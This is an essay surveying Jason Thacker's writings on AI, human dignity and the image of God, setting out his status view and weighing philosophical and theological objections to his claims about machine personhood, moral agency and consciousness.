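# Jason Thacker on human dignity, the image of God and the moral status of AI

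## Thacker's writings and the terms he uses

Jason Thacker is an American Christian ethicist who writes about technology and human worth. He teaches at Boyce College and its parent institution, the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky. He also works for the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States.

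Thacker's thesis is that human beings have their worth because God made every one of them in his image, whatever they can or cannot do. He concludes that a machine does not gain human worth by coming to reason or talk like a human being, and that people are wrong to value one another as data or output.

Thacker is an assistant professor of philosophy and ethics at Boyce College, according to its faculty page, *Jason Thacker*. He joined the faculty in June 2023, after teaching there as an adjunct since the autumn of 2021. At the ERLC, where he has worked since 2014, he is a senior fellow in bioethics and directs the Research Institute. Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry*, listed the same posts in June 2026. He has a doctorate in ethics, public theology and philosophy from Southern Seminary. When he began writing on AI, he was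 the ERLC's creative director and also held a research fellowship.

Most of Thacker's published work on AI is short and written for readers who already accept the Bible's authority. This affects which claims he argues for and which he assumes.

### The 2019 Statement

The earliest of the main texts is "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" (the 2019 Statement). Thacker told the interview programme Family Policy Matters that a dispute at Google prompted it. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used AI to process drone video. Google dropped the work and published AI principles, and other technology companies published their own ethical statements. Thacker and his colleagues wanted a framework for churches before the technology's effects were widely felt.

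He led the project and did most of the drafting. *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Word&Way, 2019) describes a five-page text that he developed with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon, read a late draft, according to AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates on AI ethics. The ERLC released the text in Washington on 11 April 2019.

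Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported about 65 initial signatories, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and well-known evangelical professors such as Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Other counts range from "more than 60" to "over 70", probably because people kept signing after the launch.

The statement has a preamble and twelve articles, each of which pairs an affirmation with a denial and cites passages of Scripture. In Article 4, on medicine, for example, the signatories affirm, in the ERLC's summary, that medical advances from AI are expressions of God's "common grace", the kindness God shows to everyone, believer or not. They then deny that death and disease can ultimately be eradicated apart from Jesus Christ. The other articles cover the image of God, AI as a technology, its relation to humanity, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war,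 public policy and the future. The last article already contains the thesis, as the signatories deny that AI will ever reach a worth equal to that of human beings.

Even supporters criticized the document on its first day. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was "a pioneering move", but found it stronger on theology than on the practical problems that new systems raise. Parker, who signed it, thought it was "anemic" on how sin affects the people who build AI and wanted a more positive picture of what the technology could do. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wanted more theological and technological diversity.

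A month later Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who uses machine learning in medical research, wrote a harsher piece for the Wall Street Journal (2019). He compared the document with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a landmark of modern evangelicalism, which 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. He wrote that the ERLC's signatories were mostly conservative American Protestants and that almost none had expertise in AI. He also objected to particular lines on informed consent and moral decision-making, and would have preferred a list of questions to declarations.

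Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). He granted that expertise would have been nice, but thought its absence did little harm because the drafters had said almost nothing about AI technology and were restating traditional Christian teaching about what humans and machines are. His argument fits the articles on the image of God and the future of AI reasonably well, but it fits less well with those on medicine, policing and personal data, where the signatories tell people what to do and knowing the field would help.

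Thacker gave his own answer in *Nine months later*, an article for the ERLC. He wrote that the narrow theology was "by design" because the drafters never claimed to speak for all evangelicals, let alone all Christians. That is a fair reply to the complaint about membership, although the words "An Evangelical Statement" in the document's title make the complaint understandable. He explained the gaps by saying that the drafters had kept the text concise and aimed for something more timeless than a response to one cultural moment.

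None of these critics disputed the central claim that human worth comes from God, so the 2019 debate does little to test it. The text was still in use within the denomination in 2023, when delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution that quotes from it.

### Books and essays, 2020 to 2024

The Christian publisher Zondervan released Thacker's book *The Age of AI* in 2020. In a review for DTS Voice, a publication of Dallas Theological Seminary, John Dyer describes it as a fuller version of the 2019 Statement, with more background, examples and guidance. Thacker begins with how to think theologically about technology, then covers the sense of self, medicine, family, work, war and privacy in turn. He ends with the possibility of a computer that thinks at a human level and perhaps has a sense of consciousness.

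In each area, Thacker discusses both good and bad uses of AI. He notes, for instance, that AI can spot things in medical scans that experienced doctors miss, but warns that computers tend to reduce people to data. Dyer remarks that concrete rules are hard to give without a great deal of detail, so Thacker often explains the issue and then urges readers to approach it with wisdom. Dyer's point is similar to Brenner's complaint about the 2019 Statement, but gentler. Dyer also notes that the book is for a popular audience and relies on futurists and technology news more than earlier works in the field did. In the ERLC's press release, Thacker said that he does not fear AI but does fear Christians "buying the lie that we are nothing more than machines."

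Thacker edited *The Digital Public Square* (2023), a collection on Christian ethics in a technological society, for the academic arm of the Baptist publisher B&H. His own chapter, "Simply a Tool? Toward a Christian Philosophy of Technology", takes up the question of whether technology is just a tool, which had become more prominent in his work since 2019. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reports that at the launch of the 2019 Statement, he stressed that Scripture never condemns a tool as evil and that human beings are the sinful party. The signatories denied only that the *use* of AI is morally neutral. By 2024 Thacker was writing that AI itself "is not a neutral tool".

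Thacker takes the point from the media theorist Neil Postman, who held that every tool inclines its users to see the world in a particular way. The earlier and later positions are compatible, since a tool can push people in a direction without being morally to blame. But the later one also explains how the harm happens. Thacker thinks people who work with powerful AI start to see humanity as a machine.

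That account frames *Defining Humanity Down* (Thacker 2024), the most developed version of his argument. The seven-page article opens an issue of the Journal of Christian Legal Thought, *Law, Faith, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose other contributors write about legal practice, labour and the legal review of AI-enabled weapons. The "irony" in the article's subtitle is that people humanize their machines and dehumanize themselves in the process. Thacker adds philosophy here by going through three older Christian readings of the image of God, each of which he ties to a human capacity, and putting a fourth in their place. He also draws on the German Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann for an account of what a person is. The article is the best starting point for testing his reasoning, because his other texts mostly give the conclusions.

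*You Are Not a Machine*, an essay for the National Association of Evangelicals, is the popular version of the journal article, and several passages match it almost word for word. Thacker wrote the essay after OpenAI released a model with a "reason" feature in September 2024. The material that is not in the article is about language. He dislikes the word "reason" for what the software does, and he is equally bothered when people describe themselves in machine terms, such as calling their bodies hardware or their faults glitches.

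### The texts of 2026

The newest document with Thacker's name on it is Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which is addressed to ministers. He was its principal drafter. Lifeway, the convention's publishing house, brought pastors, professors and denominational officials to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, on 10 April 2026 and released the text in June. In a Lifeway survey that Waggoner reported alongside the release, 10% of Protestant pastors said they regularly used AI and another 32% said they were experimenting with it, while 61% of churchgoers were concerned about its influence on Christianity.

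The old complaint about too little practical advice applies much less here. The drafters tell ministers to be open with their congregations about any use of AI, to check what it produces, to keep members' personal data out of it, and never to let it replace counselling or mentoring. But the group is narrower than in 2019, since everyone Lifeway invited was a Southern Baptist leader. The drafters repeat the thesis that people's value does not come from what they do or contribute.

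Thacker also discussed the subject with Camden Bucey on the podcast *Christ the Center*, in an episode that Reformed Forum titled *Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. The episode, number 975, is later than the Brentwood text, since number 972, Reformed Forum's *Beyond Babel* (2026), came out on 14 August. They talk about what has changed since *The Age of AI*, AI companions, transhumanism (the hope of overcoming human limits, including death, through technology), and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The core position in Reformed Forum's summary is the familiar one that nobody can earn or erase human dignity.

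Thacker's thesis has stayed the same since 2019, though his topics have changed a good deal. This is to be expected, because if human worth never depended on abilities, no new ability in a machine could count against it.

### The terms

**Image of God** (in Latin, *imago Dei*) is the teaching, from Genesis 1:26-27, that God made human beings in his image. Genesis does not define the phrase, and Thacker acknowledges that Christians have long argued over its meaning. He holds the *status view*, that the image is a standing God gives to every biological human, whatever their capacities. A **capacity** is something a being can do or undergo, such as reasoning, using language or forming relationships. A *capacity view* grounds worth or moral status in such capacities.

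Thacker uses **dignity** to mean the worth that every human being has equally and cannot lose, not dignified behavior.

Thacker takes his use of **person** from Spaemann, for whom a person is a "someone" rather than a "something". In the passage Thacker quotes, Spaemann's only criterion is biological membership of the human race. But at the end of his book *Persons*, Spaemann grants that if another natural species had an inner life, and its adults were usually rational and self-aware, all its members would be persons too. Many philosophers instead use the word for any individual being with certain capacities, such as self-awareness. Their definition might exclude a newborn, which Spaemann counts as a person because it belongs to the human race.

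Thacker does not formally define the remaining three terms, so these definitions follow common philosophical usage. A being has **moral status** if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner, not the car. A **moral agent** is a being that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A being has **consciousness** if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being.

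These last four are easy to confuse because a typical human adult is all of them at once: a conscious person who matters morally and answers for what he or she does. A dog is conscious, since it feels pain, and someone who kicks it for fun wrongs the dog itself. But it is not a moral agent, so nobody thinks it guilty of theft when it steals food. On Spaemann's criterion it is not a person either. A newborn child also cannot answer for its actions, but Thacker counts it as a person with full dignity.

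The texts do not always use these terms carefully. In the first article of the 2019 Statement, as Strode quotes it, the signatories credit each human being with "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency". A newborn and a judge can have equal worth and dignity, but not equal moral agency in the sense just given, so either the drafters meant something looser by it or they inadvertently included a capacity among the things God gives to everyone equally. The Lifeway drafters of 2026 write that AI tools are not "moral subjects", which could mean that they are not responsible for anything, that nobody can wrong them, or both. The difference matters because showing that a system cannot bear blame does not show that it has no experiences or that it could never be wronged.

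## Human dignity as a status given by God

In "Defining Humanity Down", Thacker observes that for generations people defined being human by some capacity, such as thinking, creating or using language. AI systems now do many of these things, so anyone who holds this view has to ask what still makes humans distinct. A writer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, warns that looking for an ability machines still lack leads to a "humanity of the gaps". The phrase echoes the "God of the gaps", a nineteenth-century habit of finding God only where science had no explanation yet. People said that AI would never be creative or win at Go, and each time they had to choose a different ability.

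Thacker rejects basing human worth on ability, and his main reason has little to do with machines. In Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed that humanity would probably always have the superior intellect, but he refused to base human worth on it because worth would then depend on what people do. The problem, as the 2024 article explains, is that some human beings reason poorly and some cannot reason at all.

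### Three readings of the image of God

Thacker sorts the traditional Christian readings of the image of God into three. On the *substantive* reading, which he says has been dominant through most of church history, the image is reason or a related power such as creativity or language. On the *relational* reading, it is the ability to form and keep relationships with God and other people. On the *representative* reading, human beings image God by ruling the earth on his behalf. This last reading has obvious support in the text, because the verse of Genesis that mentions the image also gives human beings dominion over the animals. The division is standard. Peppiatt's survey of the doctrine, as the *Review of The Imago Dei* describes it, has the same three readings under slightly different names.

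He thinks each reading picks out something true about most human beings, but he objects to all of them because each ties human worth to something that some people lack or have less of, because of disability, age or stage of development. In *Pastoral Bioethics and the Central Question of Being Human* (2025), a later paper for pastors, Thacker borrows a warning from the theologian John Kilner that once people define the image by attributes that vary, "the door to devastation is open".

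The objection works well against the substantive reading in its simplest form. It is less convincing against the other two, because neither has to be about ability. For Karl Barth, the theologian most often linked with the relational reading, the relationship begins with God's address to human beings, and God can address a newborn. Ruling on God's behalf can likewise be an office that a person holds without being able to carry out its duties. An infant who inherits a throne is king from the first day, although someone else has to govern for years. Read this way, both views are already close to Thacker's own.

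Other evangelicals reject the three readings for a different reason. Russell Moore, who led the ERLC when it published the 2019 Statement, argues in Christianity Today's *An Image of God for an Era of AI* that humans are not alone in having these capacities. The serpent in Eden is cunning, the Bible mentions other morally accountable beings, and people now fall in love with chatbots. Thacker's objection, that defining the image by these capacities excludes some people, matters more for ethics than Moore's because those people are the most likely to suffer from the definition.

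### The fourth reading

Thacker's own reading is the status view. He calls the image an "ontological status", meaning a standing that belongs to someone because of what they are, and he adds that nothing can change it. The 2025 paper puts the consequence plainly: human dignity "is not rooted in those attributes". (In the 2024 article a "not" has dropped out of the matching sentence, which as printed says the opposite of what he argues everywhere else.)

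Thacker builds this reading from three authors. The first is the theologian Ryan Peterson, who warns against finding what sets humans apart from other creatures and then calling that difference the image. Peterson also says that identity and function are not necessarily the same thing, which Thacker uses against the representative reading. But Peterson's own view involves more than a status. Patheos' *Book Review* (2021) describes the image in his account as human identity itself, not any part of human nature. In *Imago Dei as human identity*, Peterson holds that God created humanity to image him actively in the world, so the identity includes what humanity does and what it is to become. Thacker's view is compatible with Peterson's if someone can have a calling without being able to carry it out, but Thacker does not supply this step, which his argument needs.

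Thacker draws on Richard Lints, another theologian, to argue that the image of God in Scripture does not stand for a list of human traits. This helps to rule out the older readings, but it does not show that the image is a status.

Robert Spaemann contributes the most. He argues that a person is *someone who has* properties and is not identical with them. We call human beings persons partly because we see them reason and speak, but the person is the human being, who is still there when the reasoning stops. He concludes that there are "no potential persons". A child develops abilities, but does not develop from something into someone. He adds that membership of the human race is more than a biological label, because it places every human being in a family of persons, as somebody's son or daughter.

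Thacker could have used the Bible more here. In Genesis 9:6, God forbids murder because he made human beings in his image, and the ban has no exception for people who cannot reason or rule. This fits the view that the image is a status better than the view that it is an ability. It does not prove that the image is only a status, and the New Testament also describes believers being renewed in God's image, which sounds like something that can grow.

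Moore and the Gospel Coalition writer also dislike capacity views, but they don't adopt Thacker's alternative. According to Moore, the New Testament treats the image of God as a "who", namely Jesus. The Gospel Coalition writer thinks the image of God is only a partial framework and prefers to use the whole biblical story of creation, fall and redemption.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which came up in the Reformed Forum interview, starts from much the same point as Thacker does. It begins with humanity as "created by God in all its grandeur". Its chapter on the foundations of Catholic social teaching first presents the human person as "image of the Triune God", then turns to the equal dignity of all human beings and to human rights. The word "Triune" points to a difference in emphasis, because Christians believe that God is three persons in one, and Catholic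 writers often infer from this that God made human beings for communion with each other. This is nearer to the relational reading, but it need not exclude anyone, since God can make a person for communion even if that person is never able to take part in it. Leo also builds principles for a whole society on this foundation, including solidarity and the common good, while Thacker's article stays mostly with how Christians should see their neighbours.

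### The argument in four steps

Thacker does not lay his reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Every human being has equal dignity.
2. Every capacity that people have proposed as the ground of dignity varies between human beings, and some human beings lack it altogether.
3. So no such capacity is the ground of dignity.
4. The ground is a status that God gives to every biological human being.

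Step 3 follows from the first two only if everyone's dignity has the same ground and everyone has that ground equally. Step 4 does not follow from the other steps. Thacker accepts it because of Genesis, though someone might also accept it as the best remaining explanation once capacities are ruled out.

A newborn feels pain and hunger, but she cannot reason, speak or rule over anything, and her relationships depend almost entirely on what other people do. On Thacker's view, she already has full dignity. Someone who bases dignity on reason can reply that she will reason in a few years and that this potential is enough, so the newborn's case alone does not refute capacity-based views of dignity.

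An adult with a severe cognitive disability is a harder case for views that base dignity on capacities, because he may never reason at the usual level. He may still enjoy music, love his sister and dread the dentist. But if his capacity to feel gives him dignity, it is difficult to see why a dog does not have the same dignity. A standard high enough to exclude the dog may exclude him too. Thacker's view avoids this problem because it treats dignity as a status given by God.

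The last case is a patient whose body is alive but who will never regain consciousness. Thacker says that her dignity is undiminished. She has none of the capacities that people have proposed as the basis of dignity, so her case is the best support for step 2, his rejection of capacities. But it is also the case where readers are least likely to accept step 1, equality, without argument. Almost everyone agrees that the newborn and the disabled man matter as much as anyone else. Many people would say that the unconscious patient deserves respect, for instance that nobody may use her body for experiments, and yet doubt that her life has the same claim as a conscious person's.

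A patient's God-given status also doesn't settle how doctors should treat her. ERLC's *Created in the Image of God* (2026), a guide from the organization's research team, rules out intentionally causing a patient's death and approves of hospice care and pain relief, but this leaves questions about when doctors may stop a treatment. The status view also needs a biological account of when a human being has died. Thacker notes that new machines led medicine to move from a heart-and-lung definition of death towards one based on the whole brain. If species membership is what counts, he has to take a position on such definitions.

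### The unborn

Thacker's opposition to abortion rests on the same premises. If God gives the status to every biological human being, and an embryo is one, then the embryo has it regardless of its abilities. The ERLC team argue in the same two stages, first from science that each embryo is a distinct human being from fertilization, then from theology that every human being is a person.

Thacker's main opponent here is the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who defended abortion in a 1973 article. She distinguished being human in the genetic sense, which means belonging to our species, from being human in the moral sense, which means being a full member of the moral community. She listed five marks of a person: consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain; reasoning; self-motivated activity; communication on indefinitely many topics; and self-awareness. She did not require all five, but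 she argued that a being with none of them is certainly not a person, and she thought a fetus had none. She said the same of someone who has permanently lost consciousness.

Thacker replies that these traits are common in human beings but not required, because only biological membership in the human race makes someone a person. This reply states the disagreement clearly but gives Warren no reason to change her mind. For a newborn, Thacker can appeal to a conviction about equality that most readers already have. Many of them don't extend that conviction to a week-old embryo, so for them step 1 is itself in dispute, and Thacker has to rely on the theological premise.

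Another difficulty is that an embryo can split into identical twins for roughly its first two weeks, so some philosophers doubt that it is one individual human being during that time. Defenders of the embryo answer that one individual can later become two, as when a flatworm divides. That seems right, but it leaves them with the awkward question of which twin, if either, was there at the start.

Equal dignity can lead to different decisions in different pregnancies. The ERLC team say that doctors may remove an ectopic pregnancy, one outside the womb, because the doctors aim to save the mother and do not intend the child's death. They also say that a pregnant woman with aggressive cancer may delay treatment for the child's sake but does not have to, though they insist that the child has no less dignity than she does. The status view alone does not settle these decisions, which also depend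 on intention and on the couple's other duties.

### Objections to the premises

**Does everyone have equal dignity?** Warren's article shows that some philosophers reject step 1. In *Practical Ethics*, which Thacker cites, Peter Singer calls for equal consideration of interests, so that the same pain counts the same whoever feels it. But he does not think that every human life has equal worth, and he holds that killing a newborn is not in itself as wrong as killing a self-aware being. Thacker's best reply is to point out how much people would have to give up if they agreed with Singer. In *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, a secular treatment of the subject, the philosopher Christiano (2014) credits the idea of equal status with a central role in defeating slavery, racism and colonialism. That is a good reason not to abandon the idea lightly, but those struggles were on behalf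 of human beings who could reason and speak, so they are weaker evidence about the hardest cases, such as newborns.

The most serious challenge to step 2 comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a *range property*, which something either has or lacks even though the underlying measurement varies. For example, some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls proposed moral personality, the capacity to form a view of one's good and to have a sense of justice, as the range property on which equality rests. Everyone above a minimum would then count equally, however much their capacities differed. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, describes the appeal to a range property as one of the most promising answers to the objection that people have the relevant capacities to different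 degrees.

Thacker mentions range properties in one sentence without answering them, though good answers exist. He also describes Rawls's property as reason, which is not quite what Rawls meant. Critics of Rawls have long asked why differences above the threshold should stop mattering if the capacity gives people worth. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, replies that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying the underlying differences. On this account, which Carter calls "opacity respect", treating people as equals includes declining to look inside them and grade their abilities.

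If Carter is right, variation in a capacity does not by itself rule it out as the basis of dignity, so half of step 2 no longer helps Thacker. The other half still does, because some people lack the capacity entirely. Rawls covered infants by counting potential, but he admitted that people who permanently lack moral personality might present a difficulty, and he did not resolve it. Thacker's strongest cases are therefore the disabled man and the unconscious patient, and he would do better to drop the argument from variation and rely on them.

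Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas can avoid step 3 by saying that dignity comes from having a rational *nature*, which every human being has, including one whose injury prevents her from using it. On this view, a permanently unconscious patient is still a rational creature, just as a person under anaesthetic is. Thacker never discusses this version of the substantive reading. It is much harder to refute by pointing to human beings who cannot reason, and he might find it appealing, since it also puts what people are before what they do. The difficulty is that it relies heavily on the claim that a patient who will never think again still has a rational nature.

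Step 3 has a second gap. The hard cases show at most that reason is not necessary for dignity, which leaves open whether it is sufficient. If a member of some other species could reason, love and suffer as we do, the first three steps would give no grounds for concluding that it lacked dignity.

Singer's best-known objection applies to step 4. He argues that membership of a species is a biological fact like membership of a race, so preferring our own species just because it is ours is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism. Thacker is open to this charge where he says that only biological membership makes someone a person. On his fuller view, however, God's act gives people their status, and biology only identifies who has it.

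This raises the question of why God gave the status to this species. If he did so because human beings are usually rational, then the status still depends on reason, as a trait of the species. Spaemann's allowance for other species similarly depends on what their adults can usually do. If God had no such reason, the choice can look arbitrary. A believer can reasonably answer with Deuteronomy 7, where God chooses Israel out of love and not for its size or strength, because a gift does not have to reward anything in the person who receives it. An unbeliever will find that unsatisfying, but the position is coherent.

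**Does equal status require God?** Carter thinks that only an empirical property can ground equal status, and that society constructs the status on that basis. Others defend a plain loyalty to fellow human beings. These accounts have a large practical advantage, since they let people treat one another as equals without agreeing about God. Thacker would worry that a society can take away any status it constructs, and he insists that dignity is not ours to "gain, lose, or determine". He is right about that risk. Still, a standard can be objective without coming from God, and people who believe in a God-given dignity have also violated it. The secular accounts are unfinished, and Christiano concedes that the foundations of equality are inadequately explored, but this does not refute them.

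### C. S. Lewis and readers who reject Genesis

Thacker expects critics to object that a "status" is too thin and that he should name the feature that makes human beings valuable. He answers with C. S. Lewis's line in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that "you cannot go on 'seeing through' things forever". Lewis was attacking people who explain away every value as mere feeling, and he argued that someone who sees through everything has nothing left to see.

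The quotation supports the claim that reasons have to stop somewhere and that it is unfair to reject a basic value just because nothing more basic supports it. But it doesn't establish where reasons should stop, and Singer could use the same line about the badness of pain. A critic who asks what dignity rests on may believe in dignity as firmly as Thacker does, and is not trying to see through it.

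Lewis also fits step 1 much better than step 4. He defended basic moral principles that he found in many cultures, and he said in the book that he was not making an indirect argument for God. One could follow him by treating equal human worth as a first principle, without explaining it further. Thacker goes further and explains that worth as a gift from God.

This bears on whether Thacker can persuade anyone who rejects Genesis. He hopes to, since he writes that a better understanding of what it means to be human can work as a "moral apologetic", a defence of the faith that starts from morality. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, makes a related claim about a different account of the image, that its ethical implications bear on atheists too. But a doctrine can apply to atheists without giving them a reason to believe it. Thacker quotes Warren, who wrote that if her opponents rejected her five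 criteria, the two sides would probably have irreconcilable conceptual schemes and no objective way to settle the dispute, and he more or less agrees.

Thacker may be giving up too early. A reader with no religion who is sure that the severely disabled man has equal worth should find the case against simple capacity views troubling, and can accept it without relying on the Bible. Such a reader has no reason yet to accept step 4, at least until Thacker addresses rational nature, Carter's range property and loyalty to other human beings. A Christian who already trusts Genesis starts with step 4, and equal dignity follows from it without examining capacities.

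## Personhood, moral agency and consciousness in machines

Thacker's hard cases show at most that a human being can have dignity without being able to reason. They do not show what a machine that can reason would lack. Across his texts, he denies that machines have human worth, personhood, moral agency or consciousness. He usually does not separate these denials, but they need different arguments. Someone who thinks a future machine could feel pain, for instance, might still refuse to blame it for anything or to call it a person.

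In Article 1 of the 2019 Statement, as Christianity Today quotes it, the signatories deny that technology should "be assigned a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". If "identity" means something like personhood, this clause covers both personhood and moral agency. None of the twelve articles mentions consciousness.

### Human worth and personhood

The signatories deny human worth to AI most plainly in Article 12, where they say that AI, however far it develops, will not have a "coequal level of worth, dignity, or value" with human beings. This follows almost directly from the status view. If God gave his image to human beings alone, no ability can earn it, just as an estate manager does not become the heir by running the estate better than the heir would.

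The argument does depend on the word "alone", because something else might bear God's image even if every human being does. Genesis 1 sets human beings apart from the animals, but it does not mention anything human beings would later build. Thacker supplies the missing premise by writing that God bestowed the status on us "uniquely", which most Christians would probably accept. The word "coequal" also makes Article 12 narrower than it first looks, since a machine could have some worth of its own but less than ours.

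In the 2024 article, Thacker denies that machines are persons, calling AI tools "mere objects and machines, never subjects like you or me". If biological membership of the human race is the only criterion for being a person, as in the passage he quotes from Spaemann, then a machine is by definition not a person, however it behaves, but that definition can't settle how we should treat it.

Spaemann limits his exception to another natural species, which excludes machines, but this limit needs a defence. If a rational Martian would be a person, why should it matter whether someone built the Martian? Thacker does not address this question.

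Russell Moore once gave his ethics students at Southern Seminary, where Thacker now teaches, an exam question that tests the criterion well. As Moore recalls in Christianity Today, they had to advise a pastor about Aiden, a boy with a body of cloned human parts and a generative AI mind, who wants to repent and become a Christian. Moore cared more about the students' reasoning than their verdict. Under Spaemann's criterion, the pastor would have to find out whether Aiden's cloned body makes him a member of the human species, and nothing Aiden said about his sins would affect the answer. If Aiden had a steel body and said the same things, he would not be a person. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably holds some form of capacity view.

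Some theologians are more open to the idea that machines could bear God's image. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) considers whether machines could bear it indirectly, by being made in the image of human beings, who bear it themselves. The idea extends Philip Hefner's description of human beings as "created co-creators", creatures who share in God's work of creating. Machines would then share in that work too, and human beings would no longer be unique. In *You Are Not a Machine*, Thacker mentions talk of making machines in "our own image" and calls such language contrary to the Christian vision of the person. He gives no argument, but one follows from the status view. If the image is a standing and not a resemblance, making something that resembles us does not pass it on.

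That reply doesn't work against Anne Foerst, a Lutheran theologian who worked alongside robot builders at MIT in the 1990s. She also denied that the image of God is an ability, and took it to be God's promise of a relationship. In *God in the Machine* (2004), she argued that communities make persons by accepting them, and that they might one day accept robots. If worth is a gift from God, God is free to give it to machines too. Thacker can answer that Scripture records no such gift. This is an argument from silence, though a fairly strong one for someone with his view of the Bible.

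### Moral agency and the self-driving car

The signatories write in Article 3 that technology "is not a moral agent" and that God will judge only humanity for its actions and those of its tools. The full text, an appendix to the ERLC's church guide *The Work of Our Hands*, also includes the stronger claim that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility".

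On the status view, Thacker can't infer that a machine is not accountable just because it lacks God's image. A newborn has full dignity but is not a moral agent, so dignity doesn't depend on agency. It may also be possible to be a moral agent without having that dignity. Moore's example of accountable beings other than humans is angels, whom Paul says Christians will judge, and Scripture never says that angels bear God's image.

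The drafters' better reason is practical. They want to stop people from blaming their machines, and they insist in Article 10, on war, that human agents bear "full moral responsibility" for whatever a deployed system does. That is a good rule for generals and companies, but it does not show that a machine could never share the blame. When an officer orders a massacre and a soldier knowingly carries it out, both are fully responsible.

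To show that a machine cannot be blamed, Thacker needs an account of what blame requires. He suggests in the 2024 article that it requires knowing or understanding what one is doing, since he writes that AI tools "do not know or understand what they are doing". If that is right, a machine that kills someone is no more guilty than a landslide. But his conclusion then depends on a claim about how machines work, which he cannot derive from Genesis.

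Joshua Swamidass found Article 3 unclear for a different reason. In the Wall Street Journal, he asked about a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving and endangering its passengers. The car may have to make what looks like a moral decision. He wrote that the signatories seem to oppose handing such decisions to AI, and that a needless ban on the technology could cost lives.

The text allows a more permissive reading. The signatories refuse to hand over "accountability or responsibility", but a company can let a car choose when to swerve and remain answerable for the choice. Article 10 even refers to "actions taken by the system". Swamidass still has a point, because Article 3 approves of AI only to "inform and aid" moral decision-making, and a car that swerves in half a second acts without informing a human decision. The drafters also say that human beings are responsible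 without saying which ones, and the answer is not obvious when a car has learned its behaviour from data and no engineer chose it.

### Consciousness

Thacker relies on a passage from Spaemann about computers to deny that machines are conscious. Spaemann grants that computers already surpass human beings in many intellectual feats. But he writes that it still makes sense to say a computer does not think, because this means that the computer does not know it is thinking and "does not experience thinking".

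The distinction between doing a task and having an experience while doing it is useful because it explains how a program can win at chess without enjoying the win. But in this passage Spaemann explains what the denial means without giving a reason to believe it. He published the book in German in 1996, when hardly anyone would have asked for one.

Thacker doesn't always keep to the distinction. DTS Voice describes the human-level computer at the end of *The Age of AI* as having "a sense of consciousness". In 2024 Thacker described superintelligence as AI that outperforms humanity in everything "and gains consciousness". Both descriptions suggest that a machine becomes conscious once it is intelligent enough. If Spaemann is right, a machine could outperform us at everything and feel nothing, or have little intelligence and feel a great deal, as many animals presumably do.

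Thacker argues that machines will stay unconscious because human beings are "not simply a material being, but also a spiritual one". He says this about human-level AI, but it bears more directly on consciousness. The full argument would be that experience depends on something immaterial and that engineers can only arrange matter, so they cannot build anything that has experiences.

Dogs are also a problem for this argument, because they feel pain but lack the spiritual nature that Thacker reserves for human beings. If matter alone can feel pain in a dog, he needs another reason why it could not do so in a machine. If dogs have a lesser immaterial soul, as Thomas Aquinas thought all animals do (though he did not think an animal's soul outlived its body), he would have to explain why a machine could never have one.

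Even if only souls have experiences, it does not follow that no machine could have them. Alan Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the theological objection to thinking machines. He argued that building such machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does, since in both cases people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Thacker would say that God has given no sign of putting souls in machines, and he may well be right. But that is a claim about what God chooses to do, which is weaker than the claim that a conscious machine is impossible.

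Swamidass raised a similar difficulty about Article 12, where the signatories write that "God alone has the power to create life". He noted that Christians have traditionally used this phrase to affirm God's authority without forbidding people to have children or scientists to make new viruses. Here it seemed to declare artificial minds "either impossible or immoral". The article is about life, not minds, so perhaps he read too much into it, but the drafters could easily have made that clear. Thacker did not answer the point when he reviewed the criticism for the ERLC after nine months. Swamidass thought the AI of 2019 was mindless, but he wanted the drafters to ask whether a computer could have a mind and how anyone would know.

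There is no consensus on how to verify artificial consciousness, according to *The Anthropological and Moral Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction in the religion and science journal *Zygon*. The philosopher Jonathan Birch explains part of the difficulty in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). Chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any. Birch expects this to mislead millions of people. He also thinks that a very alien kind of consciousness might really arise in AI, and that current theories are too immature for us to tell.

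Thacker agrees with the first half of this when he says that machines "mimic or imitate" us. The mimicry is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that says it is sad. But it doesn't show that the chatbot has no experiences, since it would talk in much the same way whether or not it had them.

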